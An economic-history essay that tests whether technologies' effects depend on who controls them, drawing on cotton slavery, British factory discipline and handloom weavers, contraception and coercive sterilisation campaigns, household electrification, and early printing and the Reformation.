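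Free farmers could also have grown the cotton. In the Economic History Society's *Tawney Lecture 2019*, the economic historian Gavin Wright argues that cotton, unlike sugar, needed no large investment and could be grown efficiently on a farm of any size. Early growers used enslaved workers because they already owned them and needed a replacement for tobacco, indigo and other declining crops. In *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* (2022), Wright doubts that the South produced more cotton with slavery than free family farmers would have grown on the same land. If he is right, the gin could have brought about a similar boom without slavery. This can't be tested directly, and there are few free growers for comparison because slave plantations grew about 95% of American cotton by the 1850s. Free settlers would also have wanted the land of the Cherokee and their neighbours,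 so the expulsion of those peoples might have happened even without slavery.

Emancipation is a more direct test, since the crop and the gins stayed the same while the law changed. American cotton exports had passed their 1859 level by 1871, according to BNN Bloomberg's *How Slavery Hurt the U.S. Economy*, so large-scale cotton growing didn't depend on slavery. Research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute finds that emancipation reduced output but produced overall gains equivalent to a 4% to 35% rise in American productivity, because slavery had harmed enslaved people far more than it had benefited their owners. The range is wide because that harm is hard to measure. Any estimate also has to put a value on freedom, so it isn't independent evidence that control affects well-being.

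The mechanical cotton picker is the best evidence that a technology's effects don't depend only on who holds power. Inventors failed to build a successful picker while slavery lasted, and working machines appeared only in the 1930s. Had one arrived along with the gin, planters would have needed far fewer field workers, and the price of enslaved people might have fallen instead of rising. Planters would have had the same legal power, so the difference would have come from which step of the work a machine took over. But a lower price would not have freed anyone. Owners had already moved enslaved people from tobacco to cotton, and could have moved them again to whatever paid next. When mechanical pickers did spread in the twentieth century, many field workers lost their livelihoods, but landowners could not sell them.

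## The factory in industrial Britain

Much of the cotton that enslaved people picked in the American South went to Lancashire, where free workers made it into yarn and cloth. These workers could quit, so a mill owner's power over them depended on what else they could do for a living. In the decades after 1800 many of them had few other options, but economists still disagree about whether working under a mill owner's rules left them worse off.

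### From the cottage to the mill

Before power looms, most cotton weavers worked at home. A manufacturer gave out yarn, and on Saturday the weaver brought back the cloth and was paid by the piece. UC Davis' *Factory Discipline* (1999), a teaching text based on the economic historian Gregory Clark's research, describes how many people under this system took Monday off, a custom known as Saint Monday, drifted back to work on Tuesday or Wednesday, and sometimes worked through Friday night to finish. The manufacturer might charge a weaver for keeping work too long, but he had no say in when she worked during the week.

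In *Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism*, Thompson quotes the diary of a weaver who also farmed. On a rainy day in 1782 he might weave nine yards, but he wove less than three on a January day when his cow calved. He also recorded picking cherries, attending a Baptist meeting and going to a public hanging.

This freedom belonged mostly to the head of the household, whose control over his own week gave him partial control over his children's. In the potteries, where work followed the same irregular week, skilled men in the 1830s and 1840s spent much of Monday and Tuesday drinking. The women and children who worked for them then had to help make up the time, working fourteen or even sixteen hours a day from Wednesday to Saturday.

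In the mill, the employer decided when people started, how steadily they worked and when they rested. Large workshops could run without this control. In some, as many as 200 people rented their machines by the week and came and went as they liked. The owner hardly cared how much they worked, because slow workers paid the same rent as fast ones. Henry Houldsworth's hand spinners in Manchester still kept the traditional irregular week in 1795, but by 1816 he was enforcing a strict 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland.

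Employers enforced the new rules with fines, dismissal and locked gates. Between 1805 and 1813, one cotton mill fined workers for looking out of the window, dancing, sewing, sending for ale and, in one case, "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". At one Lancashire weaving shed, anyone who came five minutes late lost her looms for the day to a temporary weaver. Thompson quotes a witness from Dundee who said factory clocks often went forward in the morning and back at night. At another mill, the master confiscated a man's watch because he had told the others the time.

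Workers who disliked one mill could not always move to another. Acemoglu and Johnson cite reports that factory owners agreed not to hire people who had quit another employer in the same area. The law banned such agreements among employers as well as among workers, but the authorities enforced it only against workers.

### The collapse of handloom weaving

In the 1780s and 1790s, cheap machine-spun yarn made weaving at home a good living, and a weaver may have earned as much as 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week. The figures below, which Acemoglu and Johnson take mostly from a statistical study of 1910, cover the years that followed.

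| Year | Handloom weavers | Weekly earnings in pence | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | very few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 14,150 |
| About 1830 | 240,000 | 75 | at least 100,000 by 1833 |

Workers in cotton factories earned about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that a handloom weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. By 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers were left, according to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

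Handloom weavers' pay began to fall before the power loom, the usual explanation, was widespread. Rates for a piece of muslin were already falling soon after 1800, when nearly all weavers used handlooms, and even in 1813 there were only 2,400 power looms and 212,000 handloom weavers. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so high pay attracted newcomers, and the number of weavers kept rising while earnings fell. This overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline. The power loom then removed any chance of recovery, since by the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

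That order of events is a problem for the control thesis, because the weavers had lost much of their income before many mill owners could have taken it from them. But the weavers also lost control over their lives without entering a mill. By the 1830s many were working fourteen to sixteen hours a day, six days a week. They could still take Monday off without being fined, but low earnings made that hard to do. A stocking knitter in one of the free-and-easy workshops explained that he came in every day because "I have no money to go to a public house with".

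Handloom weavers stayed at their looms even after factory pay overtook theirs. In 1820 they earned a fifth less than factory workers. Some probably accepted the lower pay to keep their independence, but a man of forty often could not get a factory job. Powered weaving employed only about 11,000 people that year, and mills preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

### How many Britons worked in factories

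Popular accounts of the period can easily exaggerate the number of factory workers, because official statistics count everyone who made things. The Independent reported that manufacturing employed 36% of workers in England and Wales in 1841, but that category includes village blacksmiths and weavers working at home. *When did England and Wales industrialise?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) estimates that 43% of men already worked in manufacturing, building and utilities in 1701, before there were any cotton mills, and that the share hardly changed over the next two centuries.

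Textiles, metals and machine-making provided 13.4% of all jobs in 1851, according to Crafts, and not all of those were in factories. Farming was still the largest occupation. Macmillan's *The Early British Labor Movement* ranks domestic service second, with more than a million servants, 90% of them women. Maids who lived in their employers' houses also had little freedom to set their own hours, and new machines were not the cause.

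Most British workers never experienced factory discipline, so national averages for wages or health are weak evidence of its effects. They are better evidence of whether ordinary people shared in the gains from industry.

### Wages, heights and death rates

For a long time those gains seem to have been small. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares two widely used series and finds that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

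Allen explains both periods without referring to anyone's power over anyone else. New machinery raised the demand for capital, so profits rose. Capitalists saved and invested part of their profits, and once there was enough capital to make full use of the new techniques, wages began to keep up with output. In his model, this happens even if workers never gain a vote or a union.

Crafts thinks the pause was much milder. He corrects Allen's 46% to 39%, and he argues that workers' share of national income didn't fall. That share is the total wage bill divided by national income, which is the same as

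(w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L),

where w is the money wage, p the price level of everything the country produces, and Y ÷ L real output per worker. Between 1800 and 1840, w ÷ p grew by a factor of 1.342 and output per worker by 1.264. Labour's share started at 55.8%, so by 1840 it was

55.8% × 1.342 ÷ 1.264 ≈ 59.2%.

Allen had to measure wages against the prices of what workers bought, because better price data did not yet exist. Using the same method with Crafts's figures makes workers' share of national income appear to fall to about 51%. Factories made cloth increasingly cheap, but workers spent most of their money on other things, so their wages rose faster relative to the price of cloth than to the price of food. Profits took a much larger share of national income by 1860, but Crafts finds that this came at the expense of landlords.

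What workers could buy matters more for living standards, and Crafts estimates that real earnings were only 27% higher in 1840 than in 1770. He considers this a decent result because population was growing so fast that, if the pattern of earlier centuries had held, real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820. Other estimates of the rise between 1780 and 1840 go as high as 46.5%. Despite these disagreements, nearly everyone accepts that the handloom weavers were ruined.

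Heights are a weak check on the wage figures. Men born towards the middle of the century seem to have been shorter than those born a generation earlier, but most of the measurements come from soldiers and convicts. If good jobs drew healthy men away from the army, the average recruit could get shorter even if the population did not.

Around 1840, about one person in 46 died each year in England as a whole, compared with one in 30 in Manchester and one in 29 in Liverpool, according to *First and Second Reports of the Commissioners*. Crowding and filth explain the high urban rates better than factory discipline does, although the figures are often used against the factory. Liverpool was a port, and Bristol, another port, had a higher death rate than Leeds, which was full of mills. One part of Manchester had 33 privies for more than 7,000 people.

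Towns had been even deadlier before. *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50* shows that by 1850 infants in Manchester and Liverpool were no more likely to die than infants in small market towns had been a century earlier, partly because of smallpox vaccination. But national life expectancy, which had been rising since about 1750, stopped improving between about 1820 and 1870. *Mortality, migration and epidemiological change in English cities, 1600-1870* notes that English towns also grew fastest in this period. Factories were partly responsible because they drew people into those towns, but this harm did not come from anything overseers did.

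### What Ricardo and Thompson saw

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* reversing that view and accepting that machines could make workers redundant and leave them poorer. MIT Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) says he changed his mind after seeing weavers' wages collapse. In the article it summarises, Acemoglu and Johnson consider this influence only likely, since Ricardo sat on a committee that heard evidence about poverty but nobody has found a particular moment when he was persuaded.

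His new view depends on the difference between average productivity and marginal productivity, which is the output added by one more worker. Suppose ten weavers produce 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add ten more. After power looms arrive, four people produce 200 pieces, but a fifth would add only two, because every loom already has someone minding it. Average output has risen from 10 pieces per worker to 50, while marginal output has fallen from 10 to 2. Employers base wages on marginal output. Pay can still rise if cheaper cloth sells so well that mills need many more workers, or if the machines create new kinds of work. Spinning machines had this effect because all the extra yarn needed weaving. Power looms came at the end of the process and created no comparable shortage of labour elsewhere.

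Ricardo wrote little about who gave the orders at work. On that subject, Acemoglu and Johnson turn to Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*, which describes families who wove together, talked and sang as they worked, and ate when they chose. In Thompson's account, they resisted the power-loom sheds until poverty left them no choice, and a man who went into the mill sank from being his own master, however poor, to being a "hand". The loss of independence and the loss of income could reinforce each other. An employer who controls the working day, and whose workers can't legally bargain together, has little reason to share the profits from his machines.

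Acemoglu and Johnson draw the lesson that higher average productivity from AI won't necessarily raise wages if firms use it mainly to replace people, and that workers will find it harder to claim a share of the gains if employers also use it to monitor them. They think firms and governments can instead develop AI that gives people new tasks. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, the economist David Autor mentions an AI tool that helped clinicians with no experience of lung ultrasound record usable scans.

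The weavers' history supports the first lesson well, at least as a warning that wages can fall for decades in a booming industry. It is weaker evidence for the second, since the largest losses fell on people who worked at home with no overseer. Crafts also warns against treating the period as a precedent for AI. Steam power added almost nothing to British productivity before 1830, so the economy as a whole had not yet had the rapid labour-saving progress that people now worry about.

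### Did workers choose discipline?

In *Factory Discipline*, Clark (1994) makes the best case that mill workers benefited from the employer's control. He concludes that "Workers effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder".

In the early nineteenth century, factory workers earned about 17% more per piece than people doing the same kind of work at home or in a workshop, and about 60% more per week. They must therefore have produced over a third more each week (1.60 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.37).

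Employers must have gained something in return for the extra 17%, but better coordination seems to explain little of it. Most people assume that employers needed discipline because one missing worker could hold up everybody else. Clark tests this by imagining a mill that opens for longer each day and lets weavers come and go, provided they finish the usual week's work. This mill would spend more on coal, supervision and stocks of half-finished cloth, but the extra comes to about 3% of the wage bill, far less than the premium. The potteries had at least twenty separate stages of work and needed as much coordination as any mill, yet they stayed undisciplined into the twentieth century.

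Potters lacked expensive machinery. A mill owner who got a third more cloth out of each costly loom could afford to pay for the extra output, while a pottery owner gained little from hurrying people who worked with simple tools. This also explains why fines were so large. They were meant to change behaviour, so a typical penalty for being five minutes late was two hours' wages, many times what the delay could have cost.

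It is harder to explain why workers needed an overseer to earn more, since they could have agreed to a higher weekly quota and kept their freedom. Clark suggests that people find it hard to make themselves work for a distant reward. Starting five minutes late makes no visible difference to Saturday's pay, just as one more bite makes none to a dieter's weight, but both add up. The locked factory gate removed the temptation to start late. Clark admits that this part of his argument is speculation.

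Workers in Manchester had many employers to choose from. In 1838 the parish had 182 cotton mills, and Clark estimates that a worker could walk to at least a hundred of them. But by the middle of the century all the mills enforced fixed hours and strict rules, so a worker could change employers but could not find a mill that let her take Monday off. Her alternative to mill work was also getting worse as handloom weaving collapsed. Many of the workers were children, who had not agreed to the terms themselves and seldom kept their wages.

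Clark's evidence shows that discipline brought many adults more money, which contradicts a control thesis that treats every increase in an employer's power as a harm. It also shows that people disliked being controlled enough to demand a large premium for it, although part of the extra weekly pay was for extra work. The bargain was probably fair for a young woman who could otherwise have gone into service or worked at home, but a weaver whose piece rate had fallen by half was in a position much closer to that of Brey's man with only one possible employer.

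Far more people bought cloth than made it. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* argues that this is why the Luddites, the textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, found little support. For most Britons, the new machines meant cheaper goods and no threat to their jobs. Each household gained only modestly, because clothing took up a small part of its budget, and much of the benefit went abroad. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by 1814–16. As their price fell, so did what Britain received in exchange, and by 1840 a given quantity of exports bought little more than half the imports it had bought in 1801. Foreign customers got cheap shirts without working in a mill or having any say in how one was run. Their gain had almost nothing to do with who controlled whom, and it has to be weighed against the weavers' losses.

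### What changed after 1840

Economists broadly agree that real wages across the economy were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but cotton factory workers saw little of this growth until about 1850. Some of the improvements over the following decades affected workers' control over their lives much more than others.

**Factory laws** limited the employer's power directly. The Factory Act of 1833 restricted child labour and sent inspectors to check, and in 1847 Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day. The shorter day gave people back their evenings, though it sometimes reduced their pay. The laws deserve less credit for removing children from the mills. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) finds that children's share of cotton factory jobs had already fallen significantly before 1833, as mills found more adults with factory experience. Many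 children also remained. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) matches factory records to the 1851 census and shows that the census missed about a third of children's factory employment.

Unions and the vote gave workers a say over both pay and conditions, but they came too late to have started the rise in wages. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the reform of that year mainly helped factory owners. Most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and unions gained secure legal status only in 1871. Unions and the vote may well have kept wages rising with output afterwards. Supporters of the control thesis can also point out that the threat of unrest influenced Parliament long before workers could vote.

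Sanitation did the most obvious good, but had the least effect on who controlled whose life. Sewers and clean water saved people's lives whether or not they had any say at work. Towns built them by taxing ratepayers and overruling landlords, so, as with vaccination, they used power over others to protect health. National life expectancy began its long rise around 1870, though sanitation was only one of the causes.

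**New kinds of work** probably did more than any law to raise incomes, and they made it easier to leave a bad employer. Railways needed drivers, clerks and repairmen, and heavy industry needed people to design and maintain machines. The share of families in the lower middle class, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. Cheaper food also helped after Parliament repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846, but only by making wages go further.

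Much less changed inside the mills. In the 1890s, 21 of 32 linen mills in Belfast still locked out workers who came a few minutes late, even those on piece rates, and 29 fined them. Living standards had risen enormously since 1840, but factory discipline remained. One can reply that shorter hours, the vote and better pay had given workers far more control over the rest of their lives, and that this mattered more than being able to sing at the loom. Thompson describes how workers' aims shifted over three generations. The first had to learn the factory's hours, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay.

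## Contraception and electricity in the home

A woman can decide for herself when to start or stop taking the contraceptive pill, whereas a mill owner decided when his workers ran the looms. Contraception is not a general-purpose technology, but it provides the clearest evidence on the control thesis because governments have sometimes kept people from using it and sometimes forced it on them. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, and in the home it also gives a useful tool to the person it affects, provided she can afford to use it.

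### How young women got the pill

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. Bailey (2006), in *More Power to the Pill*, points out that a woman could take it without a man's consent or even his knowledge, which was not true of condoms or withdrawal. It was also more reliable. Goldin and Katz (2002), in *The Power of the Pill*, cite estimates that in typical use about 3% of women on the pill become pregnant in a year, compared with 12% of those relying on condoms and 20% of those using a diaphragm.

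By 1965, 41% of married American women under 30 who used contraception were on the pill. Single women had more trouble getting it. In most states people under 21 were still minors, and doctors generally could not prescribe the pill to an unmarried minor without her parents' consent. To get a prescription, some women pretended to be engaged.

The law then changed for reasons that had little to do with contraception. Young men could be drafted to fight in Vietnam at 18 but could not vote until 21. When the Twenty-Sixth Amendment lowered the voting age in 1971, most states lowered the age of legal adulthood too, so women could consent to their own medical treatment at 18. Elsewhere, courts had already ruled that minors could consent if they were mature enough to understand the treatment. Bailey dates the change to 1966 in Mississippi, 1971 in New York and 1974 in Massachusetts.

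Two women born in the same year could therefore turn 18 with the same pill on sale in both their states, while only one of them could get it without asking her parents. This is a natural experiment in who controls a technology. Suppose the share of college women who marry before 23 falls from 48% to 40% in a state that gives them access, and from 47% to 41% over the same years in a state that does not. The estimated effect of access is

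(40 − 48) − (41 − 47) = −2 percentage points.

The method assumes that early marriage would otherwise have fallen equally in both states. Bailey found some support for this. A state's wages, schooling, birth rates and female employment in 1960 did not predict when it would change its law. The only predictor was the size of its Catholic population, and states with larger ones changed their laws later.

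### Marriage, careers and first births

Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980. Nearly half of the female college graduates born in 1950 married before 23, but fewer than 30% of those born in 1957 did. Goldin and Katz argue that the pill contributed to both changes. A woman starting a long professional course no longer had to choose between giving up sex and risking a pregnancy that could end her training. Since other people were marrying later too, she also had less reason to fear that the suitable men would all be taken by the time she qualified.

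Goldin and Katz use differences between states to estimate that legal access to the pill at 18 made college graduates about 2 percentage points less likely to marry before 23, and that access by 17 made them about 3 points less likely. Effects of this size would explain 24% to 37% of the fall in early marriage between graduates born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s. They also calculate that the pill could account for 1.2 to 1.6 points of a 1.7-point rise in the share of female graduates working as lawyers, doctors, dentists or vets. This estimate is less certain because it comes from comparing women born in different years across the whole country, and feminism and laws against sex discrimination were changing their prospects at the same time.

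Bailey studied women at all levels of education. She found that early access raised participation in paid work by about 8% at ages 26 to 30, and annual hours worked by at least 68. She attributed this to later motherhood, because access also seemed to cut the share of mothers who had their first child before 22 by 7 to 9 percentage points.

The figure for births was wrong. In *Erratum and Addendum*, Bailey (2009) explains that she lost her code, could not reproduce the result, and found several errors, one of which gave a small group of women a hundred times their proper weight. The corrected fall was only 0.9 to 1.5 points. A fuller analysis still showed slightly fewer first births at ages 18 to 21, and almost no difference at ages 15 to 17, a group the laws mostly didn't affect. So the laws probably delayed some births, but too few to explain most of the increase in work.

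Evidence on pay is mixed. *The Opt-In Revolution* (Bailey, Hershbein and Miller, 2012) found that women with early access to the pill earned 8% more per hour by age 50. It attributes to the pill 10% of the narrowing of the pay gap between men and women in the 1980s and 30% in the 1990s. *Legal Access to Reproductive Control Technology, Women's Education, and Earnings Approaching Retirement* (Lindo, Pineda-Torres and colleagues) applied the same method to a different survey. It found that women with early access were more likely to have a job covered by Social Security in their late twenties and early thirties, but their hourly pay in their fifties was no higher. Both findings could be right if the advantage faded with age, and the earlier study found its strongest effects among women in their thirties.

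### The pill or abortion?

Five states legalised abortion around 1970 and the Supreme Court legalised it in the rest in 1973, just as many young women were gaining access to the pill. Myers (2012), in *Power of the pill or power of abortion*, an early draft of her study, tried to separate their effects. She consulted the statutes and court rulings and found that four earlier studies disagreed about when young women gained access to the pill in 35 states. Her dates differed from Goldin and Katz's in 27 states and from Bailey's in 20.

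With the new dates, access to the pill had little or no effect on the chance of marrying or giving birth young. Abortion had a large effect, and it was larger where a young woman could decide for herself. In the draft, legal abortion cut the share of women who gave birth before 19 by 2.8 percentage points where minors needed a parent's consent, and by 5.0 points where they did not. Myers reached the same overall conclusion in the published version, *The Power of Abortion Policy* (2017). Her final estimates are that legalisation reduced the number of teenage mothers by 34% and of teenage brides by 20%, as she summarises in Brookings' *What can economic research tell us about the effect of abortion access* (2021).

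Myers suggests that the pill failed to reduce early births because more teenagers had sex once they could get it. For example, if 30 out of 100 girls have sex and 20% of them become pregnant in a year, there are six pregnancies. If the pill lowers that risk to 12% but 50 girls now have sex, there are still six.

This result is a problem for the control thesis. States had the same pill but different rules about who could decide to use it, and on Myers's figures their rates of early marriage and motherhood were much the same. But early births are only one outcome. The pill also let women have sex with less fear of pregnancy, and it could have changed their careers without changing births. *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access*, a review from the Institute for Women's Policy Research, argues that a young woman who knows she will be able to time her children may plan for a longer education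 or a different job. Abortion also lets a woman decide whether to become a mother, so Myers's findings mostly shift the credit from the pill to another means of control. Someone who believes that a fetus has a right to life will see abortion as power over another person, and economic research can't settle that disagreement.

Later marriages and careers in law show which options women took, not how well their lives went, so health and money are better tests. Brookings cites research finding that legalizing abortion reduced maternal deaths among Black women by 30% to 40%, with little change among white women, who had already found it easier to get safe abortions. Another study followed women who sought abortions close to the legal time limit. Among those the clinics turned away, overdue debts rose by 78% relative to those who arrived just in time.

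The pill may have left some women worse off. In Goldin and Katz's model, men who marry later care more about a wife's career, so women with poor job prospects end up with worse husbands. Goldin and Katz predicted this effect but did not measure it. If the prediction is right, these women lost out without anyone gaining control over them, much like the small tomato farmers in Brey's example.

### Sterilisation by quota in India

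From 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government ruled India by decree under a state of emergency and suspended elections and civil liberties, according to the Archives of Contemporary India. It also set the states targets for sterilisation. In 1975–76 doctors performed 2,624,755 operations against a national target of 2,485,000, according to NewsDrum's *Over 1.07 cr sterilised during Emergency, exceeding target of 67.4 lakh*. The government then raised the target to 4,255,500. Deccan Herald's report of the same title (2025) gives a total of more than 10.7 million operations for the two years, which implies about 8.1 million in the second year, nearly twice the target. Singh and Vincent (2026) put the second year's figure at 8.3 million, including 6.2 million vasectomies.

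Officials filled the quotas partly by threatening people's livelihoods. The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) describes anthropologist Emma Tarlo's research on civil servants, factory workers and police who had vasectomies under pressure. One worker told her he could keep his job only if he had the operation, and that he agreed because he had a family to bring up.

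After Gandhi lost the 1977 election, the new government appointed the Shah Commission to investigate abuses. A minister told the Lok Sabha (2025), the lower house of India's parliament, that the commission had received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation and 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people. The reported deaths amount to about one for every 6,000 operations.

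More recent figures suggest that this was unusually high. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* reports just over 700 deaths between 2009 and 2012, and nearly four million sterilisations in 2013–14. If the number of operations was similar in the earlier years, roughly one in 20,000 ended in a reported death, even though most of these later patients were women, for whom sterilisation is riskier than for men. Better medicine must explain part of the difference, and many deaths probably went unreported in both periods. But quotas encouraged haste, and men who couldn't refuse the operation couldn't insist on a clean clinic.

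The campaign also seems to have done lasting damage. Singh and Vincent find that violent crime rose and stayed higher in districts where officials used more coercion. Prasad (2023), in *Impact of Forced Sterilization on Female Labor Market Outcomes*, finds that women in districts more exposed to the campaign were less likely to work in farming and sales decades later. Vaccination rates and public hospital use are also lower today where the campaign was harshest, which suggests people there still distrust government doctors. Harsh districts may have differed from mild ones in ways these comparisons miss, so the long-run effects are less certain than the deaths.

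India's campaign and the American pill differed in method as well as in who made the decision. A woman can stop taking a pill, but a vasectomy is usually permanent, so some of the harm came from the method. A fairer comparison is between two men who have the same surgery, a father of three who asks his doctor for a vasectomy and a man whose boss will dismiss him unless he has one. The first man gets the family size he wants, while the second may be unable to have children he wanted. Who controls the decision explains this difference better than the cost or design of the technology does.

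### The one-child policy in China

China's one-child policy ran from about 1980 to 2015. Officials commonly required a woman to have an intrauterine device (IUD) fitted after her first child, and one parent to be sterilised after a second. The New York Times reported in 2017 that, according to official statistics, doctors had fitted 324 million women with IUDs and sterilised 107 million between 1980 and 2014.

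An IUD normally has a string that lets a doctor remove it in minutes when a woman wants a child. Chinese doctors often fitted IUDs so that removal required surgery. This small change took away the woman's ability to refuse and made an ordinary contraceptive a means of enforcing the law.

Local officials also forced women to have abortions, some late in pregnancy. Parents limited to one or two children used ultrasound and abortion to make sure of a son, and by the 2000 census there were about 117 newborn boys for every 100 newborn girls, compared with a natural ratio of about 105. The policy was not the only cause, since sex selection also spread in India and South Korea. It is also unclear how much the coercion lowered fertility. Chinese fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by 1979, under earlier campaigns that were also often coercive.

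China's one-child policy took a decision away from parents but left some of their daughters with more control over their own lives, which fits the control thesis badly. The anthropologist Vanessa Fong found that daughters in Chinese cities who were only children benefited from having no brothers to compete with, because their parents devoted all they could to their education.

### What women did with electricity

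Even a technology that a woman can use by herself does little for her if she can't pay for it. *The Economic Harms of Restricting Reproductive Freedom* (Myers, 2024), testimony to the U.S. Senate, cites a survey in which nearly 23% of low-income women using contraception would have switched methods if cost were no issue. Cost matters even more for electricity, because a household has to pay for the connection, the power and every appliance.

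The best-known evidence that household electricity helps women comes from South Africa. After apartheid, the national power company connected large numbers of poor rural homes. In *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (2011), the economist Taryn Dinkelman studied communities in KwaZulu-Natal between the 1996 and 2001 censuses. Connected places might have been growing anyway, so she used the fact that power lines are cheaper to build on flat land than on steep land. She estimates that electrification raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points and had no clear effect on men's. Households burned less wood and used more electric lights and stoves, so women probably spent less time collecting fuel and cooking.

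Her estimate is imprecise, and a simple comparison of connected and unconnected communities shows almost no difference in women's employment. The result therefore depends on steep land having no other effect on how women's employment changed. Women's wages also seem to have fallen while men's earnings rose. If many women start looking for work in a place with few employers, they may have to accept lower pay.

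An experiment in Kenya, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2020), gave weaker results. The economists offered households in half of 150 rural communities a connection to the grid at randomly chosen prices. Nearly everyone accepted when it was free, but only about a quarter did at $171, less than half the usual price of $398. The newly connected households used very little power, and the economists found no meaningful effects on income, health or children's learning over the next few years.

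The two studies are compatible, because electricity saves time only through the appliances people run on it. A Kenyan family that could afford a few light bulbs and a phone charger still cooked over a fire, so the woman who gathered the wood gained no free time. In South Africa, some households switched to electric stoves, and at least some paid work was available to women there.

Money and jobs are not the only obstacles. Joann Vanek found in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, even though most of their homes had gained electricity, running water and washing machines in between. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that the machines mostly replaced the work of servants, husbands and children, while families came to expect cleaner clothes and better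 meals. The housewife did more of the work herself and spent the hours she saved meeting her family's expectations. A woman could take the pill without telling her husband, but it was hard to hide free time from him, and he might want a say in how she used it.

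## Printing presses and radio stations under different owners

Unlike an electric stove, which helps whoever cooks on it, a printing press or radio transmitter mostly affects people who don't own one, because its owner decides what they can read or hear. Europe's printing presses soon had thousands of owners, while a single government could take charge of every radio station in Germany. If the effect of a technology depends on who gains control over whose life, this difference in ownership should have mattered a great deal.

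### Thousands of printers

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. The hard part was casting the type, which took a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony. For decades, almost everyone who knew how to do it was a German printer, and most of them had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their former apprentices. By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Guild rules didn't cover the new trade, so anyone who knew the method and could raise the money was free to open a press. But a full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, so most people used print only as readers.

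*Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) compares cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at about the same rate over the previous century, but the cities with presses grew about 20 percentage points more over the next century.

Printers may have chosen places that were about to prosper. To address this, Dittmar uses each city's distance from Mainz. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early, because a printer who found a good town close to home had little reason to travel further. Distance from Mainz did not predict a city's growth before 1500, but it did afterwards. If distance affected growth only through printing, an early press added about 78 percentage points to a city's growth over the sixteenth century, but the margin of error extends almost to zero, so the lower estimate is safer. The gains were concentrated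 in ports, and elsewhere they were small and not statistically significant.

Ports probably gained most because merchants could use what printers sold. From the 1480s, presses produced large numbers of arithmetic textbooks that taught students to calculate interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. Cheap books also helped some poor people. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered Europe penniless and started school at 18. He made rope in Zurich to support his reading, taught himself Hebrew and Greek, and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

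His life is a good example of someone gaining control over his own future, but city growth measures well-being only indirectly. More people died in towns than were born there, so towns grew by attracting migrants. The migrants must have expected something better, such as higher wages, but they did not necessarily live longer.

Printing had so many owners that it was hard for anyone to control. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar follows more than 7,000 printing firms in over 300 cities up to 1600. When an owner died early, his firm's output fell sharply, but new printers moved in and competition in the city rose. If a ruler shut down a troublesome printer, competition would presumably have increased in much the same way.

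### The Reformation and the wars

The Catholic Church was one of the printers' best early customers. It ordered indulgences, which promised believers a lighter punishment for their sins, and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. In 1517, Martin Luther attacked the sale of indulgences. By 1520 he had written 30 publications, which sold more than 300,000 copies.

Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, also uses distance from Mainz, and estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect shrank to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600, as politics became more important and presses spread. Historians have long argued about this link. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Germany during Luther's early years but doubt that other countries followed the same pattern.

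Readers of Luther could compare his ideas with what their priest told them, which gave them more control over what they believed. But many were not free to act on their beliefs. In cities such as Strasbourg and Ulm, the council brought in reforming preachers and settled the question of religion for everyone. Some councillors also wanted the Church's property.

Print also helped spread the religious divisions behind some of Europe's worst wars. During the Thirty Years War of 1618–48, parts of north-eastern Germany lost as much as 30% of their population, and the output of German presses fell by about 80%. In Dittmar's simplest comparison, cities with early presses grew only 7 percentage points more than other cities between 1500 and 1800. He thinks the wars may have cancelled out much of the economic benefit of printing, and that they were connected to printing because Protestants had relied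 on the press to spread their message. Printers in Protestant cities concentrated on religious propaganda, which did little for trade.

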